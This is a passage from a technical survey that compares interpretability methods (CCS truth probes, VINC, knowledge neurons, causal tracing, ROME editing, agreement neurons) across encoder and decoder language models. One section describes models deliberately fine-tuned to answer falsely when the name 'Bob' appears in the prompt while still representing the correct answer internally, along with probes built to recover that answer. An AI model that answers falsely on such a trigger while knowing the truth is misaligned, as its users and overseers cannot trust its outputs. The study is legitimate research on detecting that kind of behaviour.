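Roger also asked how much of CCS's accuracy comes from its training. Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Scoring each probe with whichever labelling gives higher accuracy guarantees at least 50%, and if true and false texts form well-separated clusters, many directions will partly separate them. So 50% is too low a baseline for CCS in any architecture. In a reply to Roger's post, Burns agreed about the baseline but noted that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors.

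Next, Roger trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, the first probe trained on all the datasets scored 92%, and the second, which could not use the first probe's direction, scored 91%.

This doesn't mean that the model has twenty separate representations of truth. If every true text had the hidden state (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate would separate them perfectly. The coordinates are all at right angles, but the two groups would differ along only one direction. Roger's results resemble this case. When he removed the direction between the average true state and the average false state, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about chance. Burns took this to suggest that there may be only one truth-like feature in practice.

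Erasing the direction that CCS finds leaves nearly all the information about truth in place, so a model whose behaviour stays the same afterwards may still be using that information. An apparent difference between an encoder and a decoder in such a test could come from how much information each erasure left behind.

Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. Probes with losses this high often confidently called both answers true or both false. They were still accurate, because the more extreme of the two probabilities was usually right. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that CCS is best seen as a way of clustering texts.

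### Features other than truth

A more basic objection applies to any architecture. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that probes for arbitrary features can achieve a perfect CCS loss. The feature can be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. For questions with a z, the probe gives 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text, and for all others it does the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, and the probe's final answer is "yes" exactly when the question contains a z.

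The proof shows that functions other than truth can achieve an equally low loss, in an encoder or a decoder. It doesn't show that a linear probe can express those functions of the hidden states, or that training would find them. That depends on which features are prominent in the model, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it experimentally.

The study tested two encoder-decoders, T5-11B and its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and the 70-billion-parameter decoder Chinchilla. The probes used activations from the encoder's output in the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla. In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of film reviews. Both texts in a pair had the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would fail the consistency test. To pass, it would have to combine the added word with the proposed answer, for example by grouping "positive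 … Banana" with "negative … Shed".

In Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, and many CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. Others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. T5-11B showed a similar pattern on two of three datasets, with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, though some of its CCS probes also detected the random word.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues told the model what a character called Alice thought of each review. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of her opinion made the probes follow it instead of the review, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The same failure therefore appears in encoder states and in a decoder. The clearest difference is between the two versions of T5, which share an architecture. As with UnifiedQA, fine-tuning seems to matter at least as much as attention direction. Farquhar and colleagues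 acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all. A probe that only checked whether the proposed answer repeats the word in Alice's opinion would produce the same result.

A subtler experiment gave different results across models. In the prompt, Alice was described as disliking capitalism, and she answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company. In Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. T5-11B's probes seemed mostly to detect whether the text was about a company, even when the prompt left out Alice's bias. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes stayed accurate throughout.

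Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a similar objection earlier in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. The probe could instead have found a character's beliefs, which can be just as consistent.

Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different people and groups believe helps a model predict internet text. That argument seems as relevant to masked training as to next-token training, since the missing word in a statement of someone's opinion also depends on what they think.

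### Truth probes with labels

A supervised probe avoids some of these problems because its training examples are labelled true or false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probes still work when a decoder gives false answers. They fine-tuned eight decoders from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families separately on each of 12 tasks, making 96 models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob".

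The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. If a probe had learned only what the model was about to write, it would have followed Bob's errors. They measured how far each probe got from an untruthful floor to a truthful ceiling:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

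The floor was a probe trained on Bob's answers (0.53 on average), and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87).

| Probe on pairs of texts | Training examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| Difference between average true and false states | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
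| Strongest direction of the pair differences | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 |
| Strongest direction of the pair differences | All questions | 0.36 |

These decoders represented the correct answer while giving a wrong one. A probe trained with the correct answers as labels did almost as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's, with final-layer AUROCs of 0.862 for Bob and 0.867 for Alice. CCS had trouble finding the right direction. Its supposed advantage is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer, but adding Bob's questions and the hard questions to its training data made it much worse.

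The choice of layer mattered here too. Supervised probes from the middle layers usually followed the truth in Bob's contexts, while some from later layers followed the model's output. CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, although its accuracy was often low even on the kind of question it was trained on. In Mistral 7B, CCS depended heavily on prompt format. When the researchers replaced a single prompt format with a mixture, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 0.67 to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct raised CCS's share to 0.52.

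#### VINC

The probe that uses the strongest direction of the pair differences has no term for logical consistency. Burns and colleagues had included it in 2022, and it averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed why it comes so close. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of a pair's "yes" and "no" texts along some direction. The gap between them has the variance

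$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \mathrm{Var}(s^+) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s^+, s^-) + \mathrm{Var}(s^-),$$

which is largest when each position varies widely and the two move in opposite ways. The method therefore already favours directions in which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

The team built on this with VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance). The invariance term favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score. A later version, VINC-S, adds supervision from labelled examples. The weighted terms form a single matrix, so a standard calculation finds the best direction without a random start.

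On the quirky models, VINC-S did only slightly better than simpler methods. Averaged over all layers with standardised prompts, its best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the difference between average true and false states and 0.611 for the strongest direction of the pair differences. Those settings left out the negative-covariance term, which expresses the logic of negation, because it lowered the scores. This fits poorly with the idea behind CCS. The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

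*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) later combined CCS, VINC and supervised probes in one software package. Its documentation includes commands for running them on both DeBERTa and GPT-2, which makes it easier to compare encoders and decoders directly.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) re-examined the original CCS loss to learn why CCS works on some datasets but not others. They trained CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a decoder, from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. At the answer token, accuracy averaged 99% on statements about cities, 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews. So CCS can work well on a decoder, at least on simple statements and sentiment. Results on harder datasets were poor or unstable. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71%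 but ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the start.

Schouten and Bloem then removed one term of the loss at a time. On film reviews, CCS scored 87% with both terms, 81% with only the confidence term and 60% with only the consistency term. On Amazon reviews the figures were 93%, 94% and 67%. Besides preventing constant answers of 0.5, the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Without it, a probe can satisfy the consistency term by choosing a direction along which they barely vary.

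They concluded that consistency should be judged relative to how much the states vary, and that this removes the need for gradual training. Let the rows of $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the centred states of the "yes" and "no" texts. When the two states in a pair are added together, anything they share gets larger and anything on which they are opposed cancels out. Subtracting the original variation from the variation of these sums gives

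$$(X^+ + X^-)^\top (X^+ + X^-) - \big(X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-\big) = X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+.$$

The best direction is the eigenvector of this matrix with the most negative eigenvalue. In the cat example, the truth numbers were 2 and −1.5, so the pair contributes 2 × 2 × (−1.5) = −6 along the truth direction. A shared trait with a value of 3 in both texts would contribute 2 × 3 × 3 = +18 along its own direction.

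The new method matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and scored between the best and worst CCS runs where CCS depended on its random start. The eigenvalues also show when a dataset contains more than one contrast. One eigenvalue stood out clearly for Amazon reviews, while two did for COPA, a dataset about likely causes and effects. The top direction for COPA represented sentiment, separating "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The next one predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

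Schouten and Bloem's results may help explain what happened when Roger added a suffix to GPT-J's inputs. They probed Llama-2 at the answer and the full stop after it. For statements about cities, the strongest direction in the pair differences scored 99% at the answer but only 51% at the full stop, where the next-strongest direction scored 97%. The information about truth was still present one token later, but it was no longer the most prominent difference. CCS and the eigenvalue method both stayed near 99% at the full stop.

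Schouten and Bloem varied both the country and the word "not" in sentences about cities and found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second depended on whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and the third showed whether the statement was negated. Finding the same three directions in an encoder would be better evidence that the pattern transfers than similar CCS scores would be.

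### Stress tests on Llama 3.1

Most truth-probe datasets have equal numbers of true and false examples, few distracting features, and a definite answer to every question. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested the base 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, which are decoders. The methods included prompting, the strongest direction of the pair differences, a supervised probe trained on easy comparisons between numbers, and CCS. None was reliable on any of the three kinds of dataset.

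To test distracting features, the team took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one solution at random and added extra punctuation, changed its tense, or had a character agree with it. Accuracy fell most for the most noticeable features. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with "Banana" and "Shed", but these tests used material much closer to real use.

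Unequal numbers of true and false examples cause problems for CCS because it subtracts separate averages for the "yes" and "no" texts. If the right answer to every training question is "yes", all the "yes" texts are true and all the "no" texts are false, so the subtraction removes the average difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. A researcher looking for rare malicious code would face nearly this situation. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance with sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe.

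Their third challenge mixed mathematics with political value judgements, to test whether the methods would give confident scores only when a question had a definite answer. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labelled easy examples to unsupervised training, sometimes helped but did not solve any of the three challenges. The supervised probe's poor result makes the good results on the quirky models less reassuring, because even if a decoder represents the truth clearly, a probe trained on easy labelled examples can pick up something else when the task changes.

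## Neurons for facts and grammar in both kinds of model

Researchers who use truth probes look for a direction in the whole hidden state. Others have looked for individual units that help the model produce particular facts or follow particular grammar rules. They usually change these units and measure the effect on the output, which is better evidence that the model uses them than a probe score is. The best-known claim of this kind, about "knowledge neurons", was first made about BERT.

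### Scoring BERT's feed-forward units

A feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \mathrm{gelu}(h W_1)\, W_2,$$

where gelu passes on large positive numbers and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Each column of $W_1$ holds a pattern, and the block measures how well the input $h$ matches it. After gelu, the result is the activation of one unit, which determines how much of the unit's own row of $W_2$ goes into the block's output. Geva and colleagues had compared this in 2020 to a memory that looks up values by their keys. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and proposed that a handful of these units express each fact.

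BERT-base has 3,072 such units in each of its 12 layers. Dai and colleagues gave it prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every unit at the masked position. Write $P(w)$ for the probability of "Dublin" when a unit has the value $w$, and $\bar w$ for the unit's normal value. The unit's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The integral, known as an integrated gradient, adds up the small changes in probability as the unit goes from zero to its normal value. The total is how much the probability would drop if this one unit were set to zero. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50 and would give it 0.44 without the unit, the score is 0.06. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

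A unit could also score highly because it helps with the grammar of the prompt. The researchers therefore worded each fact in about nine ways on average. For each prompt, they kept the units that scored more than a fifth of the top score, then kept only those shared by most of the prompts. They first required a unit to be shared by 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this figure until the average number of units was between two and five.

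They found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but because of that adjustment, the number is weak evidence of how many units BERT needs for a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average, while facts about the same relation shared 1.23. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers.

Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. The result for zeroing is partly circular, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures what happens when a neuron goes to zero. A test on new text is more convincing. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and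 the answer, with the answer masked, but only 0.019 on texts that mentioned just the subject. In the examples Dai and colleagues print, the texts that activated the neurons least contained both names but usually didn't state the relation between them.

### The same search in decoders

The search needs only a prompt and the probability of an answer, so it can run on a decoder too. The main restriction is that a decoder's prompt must end where the answer begins, whereas BERT's blank can be anywhere in the prompt.

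Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, compared mBERT with mGPT, a decoder trained on 61 languages. They also changed the method by starting each unit not at zero but at the value it took when they replaced a word of the prompt with a neutral token (a mask token in mBERT and an end-of-text token in mGPT). To judge the results, they suppressed or boosted the neurons and divided the change in the target fact's probability by the change in an unrelated fact's. They added the ratios for suppression and boosting, so a higher total means a more precise intervention.

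| Prompts | Method | mBERT (encoder) | mGPT (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 3.94 | 5.21 |
| English | Adapted | 4.04 | 5.60 |
| Chinese | Original | 5.58 | 5.44 |
| Chinese | Adapted | 10.29 | 7.86 |

Even the original method did about as well on the decoder as on the encoder, so the method transfers, but it found knowledge neurons in different layers. mBERT's were mainly in its final layers, while mGPT's were in early, middle and final layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a decoder refines its features towards the next word at every layer, whereas an encoder forms high-level features near the end. The different baselines may also have contributed, because mBERT saw mask tokens throughout its training, but an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence is unusual input for mGPT.

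Some neurons were identified for the same fact in both English and Chinese. In both mBERT and mGPT, most of these were in the last one or two layers. Editing them changed Chinese facts much more precisely than editing the neurons found with English prompts, with scores of 7.2 against 2.3 in mBERT and 8.9 against 2.4 in mGPT. For English facts the advantage was slight, and editing each language's neurons in turn worked even better.

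Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one had little effect on a fact, but suppressing both made the model much less likely to produce it. Such pairs exist in mBERT, mGPT, English BERT and GPT-2, so in both kinds of model, a neuron may contribute to a fact even if suppressing it alone has little effect.

### Grammar in the same units

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether grammar can be located in a few feed-forward units, as facts can. If so, it would be odd to call those units stores of knowledge. They ran the same search used for facts on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using BERT-base, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B.

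In "Carl cures those horses", BERT can fill the slot before "horses" with "those" or, wrongly, "that". The researchers picked out one unit in its tenth layer for every pair of words with "these" or "those", and one in its eleventh layer for most pairs with "this" or "that". When they set the tenth-layer unit to zero, words such as "two", "both" and "several" also became less likely before plural nouns. But so did "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The unit seems to respond to which words tend to occur together as well as to the grammatical rule.

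The two units may also be specific to choosing a determiner. Neither is in the published lists for sentences where BERT has to choose between "mouse" and "mice" after "this". GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 could be tested only on choosing the noun, because a decoder has to pick "those" before it has seen "horses".

The study uses three measures of how well a fact or rule localises. The first is the number of neurons that at least 70% of the prompts share. The second is the share of prompts the researchers had to require to end up with two to five neurons. For the third, they treat each prompt's scores as a vector, scale all $n$ vectors to length one, and find the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix they form:

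$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

This is 1 if all the prompts give the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are at right angles. For two prompts it is simply the size of their cosine similarity. The table gives medians of the published values over 34 factual relations and over the four sets of determiner–noun sentences that all three models could take. (The rows for BERT and GPT-2 facts seem to have been sorted separately from their labels, which doesn't affect a median.)

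| Model | What the prompts test | Neurons at 70% | Share required | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | Facts | 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| BERT (encoder) | Agreement | 7.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | Facts | 9.8 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | Agreement | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (decoder) | Facts | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (decoder) | Agreement | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

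Niu and colleagues conclude that grammar localises in the same way as facts. In BERT, grammar localises at least as well as facts, while the results for LLaMA-2 are mixed. In GPT-2, the conclusion doesn't hold for determiner-noun agreement, because its highest $R^2$ (0.24) is below the lowest for any factual relation (0.27). Facts localise to a similar degree in BERT and GPT-2, so the finding about facts transfers.

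The neurons' locations don't consistently separate encoders from decoders either. BERT's neurons for both facts and grammar were in the top layers. When the determiner came right before a regular noun, most of GPT-2's agreement neurons were in its first layer and others were near the end, similar to what Chen and colleagues found in mGPT. When an adjective came between the determiner and the noun, most were in its last four layers. LLaMA-2's were mostly in its last two layers, as in an encoder.

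Niu and colleagues take BERT's results as evidence against the view that it handles syntax in lower layers than meaning, a view Niu, Lu and Penn had already questioned in 2022. But the search selects units by their effect on the model's output at the blank, and these units are likely to be in later layers. A probe could still detect grammatical information in earlier layers.

Editing these neurons has a limited effect in both kinds of model. Switching off BERT's number units reversed its choice in at most 5.2% of sentence pairs, and the effects were weaker in LLaMA-2, where each unit matters less. Niu and colleagues cite tests of fact editing by Yao and colleagues (2023). On two datasets, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer 22.5% and 47.9% of the time in T5-XL, an encoder-decoder, but only 11.3% and 1.7% of the time in GPT-J, a decoder.

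### Causal tracing

The best-known method for locating facts in decoders restores parts of a damaged run instead of scoring units. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 and used it on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
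3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one hidden state, or the output of a few neighbouring blocks, to its recorded value.

The indirect effect of the restored part is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

If noise cuts the probability from 0.60 to 0.05 and one restoration raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.30. In GPT-2 XL, the indirect effects were largest for feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, and for attention in later layers at the last token of the prompt. The usual interpretation is that the feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about the subject and attention then carries the answer to the last token.

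The last token of a name is an obvious place for a decoder to process facts about it, because that is the first position that can draw on the whole name, whereas in an encoder every token of the name can. The closest test of this difference is *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024). Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues noted that earlier work had mainly studied English autoregressive models, and they traced facts through mT5, an encoder-decoder, and two multilingual decoders, XGLM and EuroLLM.

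In mT5 the last subject token mattered most, but the first mattered almost as much, as expected with bidirectional attention. The effect also spanned every encoder layer, whereas in EuroLLM it appeared only in earlier layers. This is probably because mT5's decoder receives only the encoder's final output, so every encoder layer comes before the subject's information reaches the decoder. In a decoder-only model, that information can move to later tokens in the middle layers, after which restoring the subject no longer helps much.

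XGLM had no early feed-forward site, even in English. On this measure, mT5 resembles EuroLLM more than XGLM does, though XGLM and EuroLLM are both decoders. The three models were more alike shortly before the output, where both attention and feed-forward blocks mattered in all of them, while attention dominated in GPT-2 XL. Fierro and colleagues also checked which blocks' outputs already indicated the right answer. In mT5, these were mainly the cross-attention blocks, which function similarly to ordinary attention in GPT-2 XL.

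The two-site pattern also appears in larger decoders. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities in Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27b. It found one site on the subject in the middle layers and another later on, and the sites were at similar depths in different languages.

Even within one decoder, the account that fits recall of facts doesn't fit grammar. When Niu and colleagues traced determiner–noun agreement in GPT-2 XL, they didn't find the division between early feed-forward blocks and late attention seen for facts. For subject–verb agreement, the order was reversed, with attention having its strongest effect around layer 25 and the feed-forward blocks at layers 30 to 35.

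### Rank-one editing

Having located facts in the middle feed-forward blocks, Kevin Meng and colleagues built an editing method on the result, called ROME (rank-one model editing). It changes the second matrix of one block so that the subject retrieves a different fact. Let $W$ be that matrix, written so that it multiplies a column vector, and let $k$ be its usual input at the subject's last token, averaged over several prompts. The researchers first search for an output $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. As *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) puts it, they then want the smallest change $\Delta W$ for which $(W + \Delta W)k = v$. That change is

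$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

For any other input $k'$, the output shifts by $(v - Wk)$ times $k^\top k' / k^\top k$. The shift is zero if $k'$ is at right angles to $k$, and half as large as the shift for $k$ if the ratio is one half. ROME's full formula, which *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reproduces, also accounts for which inputs are common, so that the edit disturbs them less. The model uses the same edited matrix at every position, so the edit can affect any token whose input resembles $k$. The change is also detectable because it has rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this to identify the edited layer.

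The algebra of rank-one editing works on any matrix that multiplies a vector, including those in BERT and T5, and doesn't depend on the causal mask. Few people seem to have tried it outside decoders, though. *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (2022) applies it to the encoder's feed-forward layers to correct errors such as hallucinations in sequence-to-sequence tasks. It chooses a layer by trying the edit on each one, which takes little compute, rather than by causal tracing. For BERT, the nearest equivalent is the "knowledge surgery" of Dai and colleagues, who updated facts and erased relations by changing the weights attached to knowledge neurons.

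Even a successful edit wouldn't prove that the edited layer stores the fact. According to Niu and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing results don't match the effects of ROME well.

ROME's edits in decoders are also narrower than they first appear. After editing, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B gave the new answer to the edited prompt at least 96% of the time. But after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it say that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Across whole datasets, both models scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the original prompts.

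The failure on reversed statements fits the prediction that a decoder recalls facts mainly in the order it learned them. To find out whether masked models do better, researchers would need to make the same edit to encoders and decoders that learned the same facts in training.

### How much one neuron contributes to agreement

Subject–verb agreement allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have run nearly the same experiment on masked and autoregressive models. The experiments use causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a change in the output passes through one part of the model.

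In the prompt "The doctor near the cars ___ it", the right verb form is "observes". Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong form, "observe", divided by that of "observes". Suppose the model gives "observe" 0.10 and "observes" 0.40, so $y = 0.25$. If replacing "doctor" with "doctors" swaps the two probabilities, $y$ becomes 4. The total effect is the relative change in $y$, $4/0.25 - 1 = 15$.

To find out how much one neuron contributes, the researchers keep "doctor" in the prompt but give that neuron the value it would have had with "doctors". The relative change in $y$ is the neuron's natural indirect effect:

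$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{one neuron changed}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1,$$

averaged over many prompts and verbs. If "observe" now gets 0.12 and "observes" 0.32, the ratio is 0.375 and the effect is $0.375/0.25 - 1 = 0.5$. A positive value means that the neuron pushes towards the right verb form, and a negative one that it pushes towards the wrong form. The word "natural" refers to the neuron taking a value it would have on a real sentence, unlike one set to zero.

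"Neuron" also means something different here. The neuron counts that Mueller and colleagues report equal the number of coordinates in the hidden states, including the input vectors, whereas knowledge neurons are units inside feed-forward blocks. The two sets of findings therefore can't be matched neuron by neuron.

### Two patterns across the layers

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects in five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models. When the subject came right before the verb, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing towards GPT-2's last layers. When anything came between the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the input and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end of the network. Transformer-XL, another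 autoregressive model, showed the same two patterns.

XLNet showed only the second pattern. It learns to predict words in many orders, though the researchers tested it from left to right. They suggested that this varied training had kept it from developing a separate mechanism for neighbouring words. If so, masked models might also have a single pattern, since they too learn to use words on both sides.

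*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) repeated the experiment on mBERT, on separate BERT-type models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and on the multilingual decoder XGLM. Every model showed two layer patterns in every language, one when the subject and verb were next to each other and one when they were not. The two patterns therefore transfer between masked and autoregressive models. XLNet's single pattern has been attributed to its training on many word orders. The new result makes that explanation less convincing, at least if it is extended to bidirectional training in general, because the BERT-type models are also bidirectional and have two patterns. It remains open whether the two patterns come from two mechanisms or from one mechanism whose result the model uses differently.

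### Neurons shared between languages

mBERT and XGLM differed most in how much their agreement neurons overlapped between languages. Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and type of sentence, then counted how many neurons each pair of sets shared. The overlap between languages was significantly above chance for every type of sentence in XGLM, but in mBERT only for some types in which other words separated the subject and verb. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

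Within a single language, both models reused neurons across sentence types. In English, these neurons hardly overlapped with those that mattered for common word pairs or for plausible combinations such as "red apple". This suggests that the neurons respond to agreement itself in both models.

The two models also differed in how widely subject-verb agreement was spread across neurons. The researchers changed increasing numbers of neurons at once, starting with those that had the strongest effect, and recorded the number at which the combined effect peaked. The last column gives this number for English sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs.

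| Model | Layers | Parameters | Neurons | Share changed at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 12 | 110 million | 9,984 | 5.8% |
| mBERT (encoder) | 12 | 110 million | 9,984 | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 (decoder) | 24 | 345 million | 25,600 | 25.0% |
| XGLM (decoder) | 24 | 564 million | 25,600 | 16.5% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that masked models concentrate agreement in fewer neurons. But the decoders have twice as many layers and three to five times as many parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 spread agreement more widely than smaller ones, so size alone could explain much of the difference. French also goes against the trend, with peaks at 29.8% in mBERT and 24.0% in XGLM.

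Model size is a less obvious explanation for XGLM's greater overlap between languages. Thirty neurons are a smaller share of XGLM's total than of mBERT's, so chance would produce less overlap in XGLM. mBERT also has to fit 104 languages into a fifth as many parameters, which should encourage sharing. But the experiment can't rule out that a larger model learns a more general rule.

The choice of words may also matter. When Mueller and colleagues replaced their English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top neurons changed more in mBERT than in XGLM. If mBERT's top neurons depend partly on the particular words, they will differ between languages even where the model handles agreement similarly.

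A masked model also sees what follows the verb. In "The doctor near the cars ___ it", mBERT can use "it" to infer that the gap holds a verb that takes an object, though the word doesn't show whether the subject is singular. XGLM sees only the words before the gap, so it must also assign probability to other continuations, such as another phrase about the cars. Comparing only two forms of one verb removes some of this difference, but the models may still compute their preferences differently.

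mBERT's overall preference for the right verb form was weak, with total effects often close to zero, even though its strongest neurons together had effects in the hundreds. Many other neurons pushed slightly the other way and cancelled them out. Behavioural tests alone could therefore make an encoder look less sensitive to grammar than parts of it are.

### Agreement units in newer decoders

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for agreement units in seven decoders of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. For each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena, they compared hidden states at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected as units the 1% of coordinates whose size differed most reliably. Because they compared states at the end of the sentence, they could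 include sentences in which the determiner changes and the noun comes later, which Niu and colleagues had to leave out for decoders. These sentences shared 86% of their units with sentences in which the noun changes, the highest overlap between any two phenomena.

Subject–verb, determiner–noun and anaphor agreement also shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Some of this overlap may come from a general response to odd sentences. When the researchers swapped in words that made a sentence strange but still grammatical, the units they identified overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

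Setting a phenomenon's units to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The average drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, so a method that finds units with a clear causal role in one decoder may find hardly any in another.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that English agreement units in Gemma overlapped with Russian ones by about 10% and with Chinese ones by about 2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement. These results support Mueller and colleagues' finding in XGLM that some of a decoder's agreement units are shared between languages but most are separate. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested no encoder, so the evidence that masked models share fewer agreement units between languages still comes mainly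 from mBERT.

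## Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

The logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* applied to GPT-2, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Researchers can apply GPT-2's output matrix directly to any layer, but have had to adapt the method for other architectures.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

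$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U.$$

The final state is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero.

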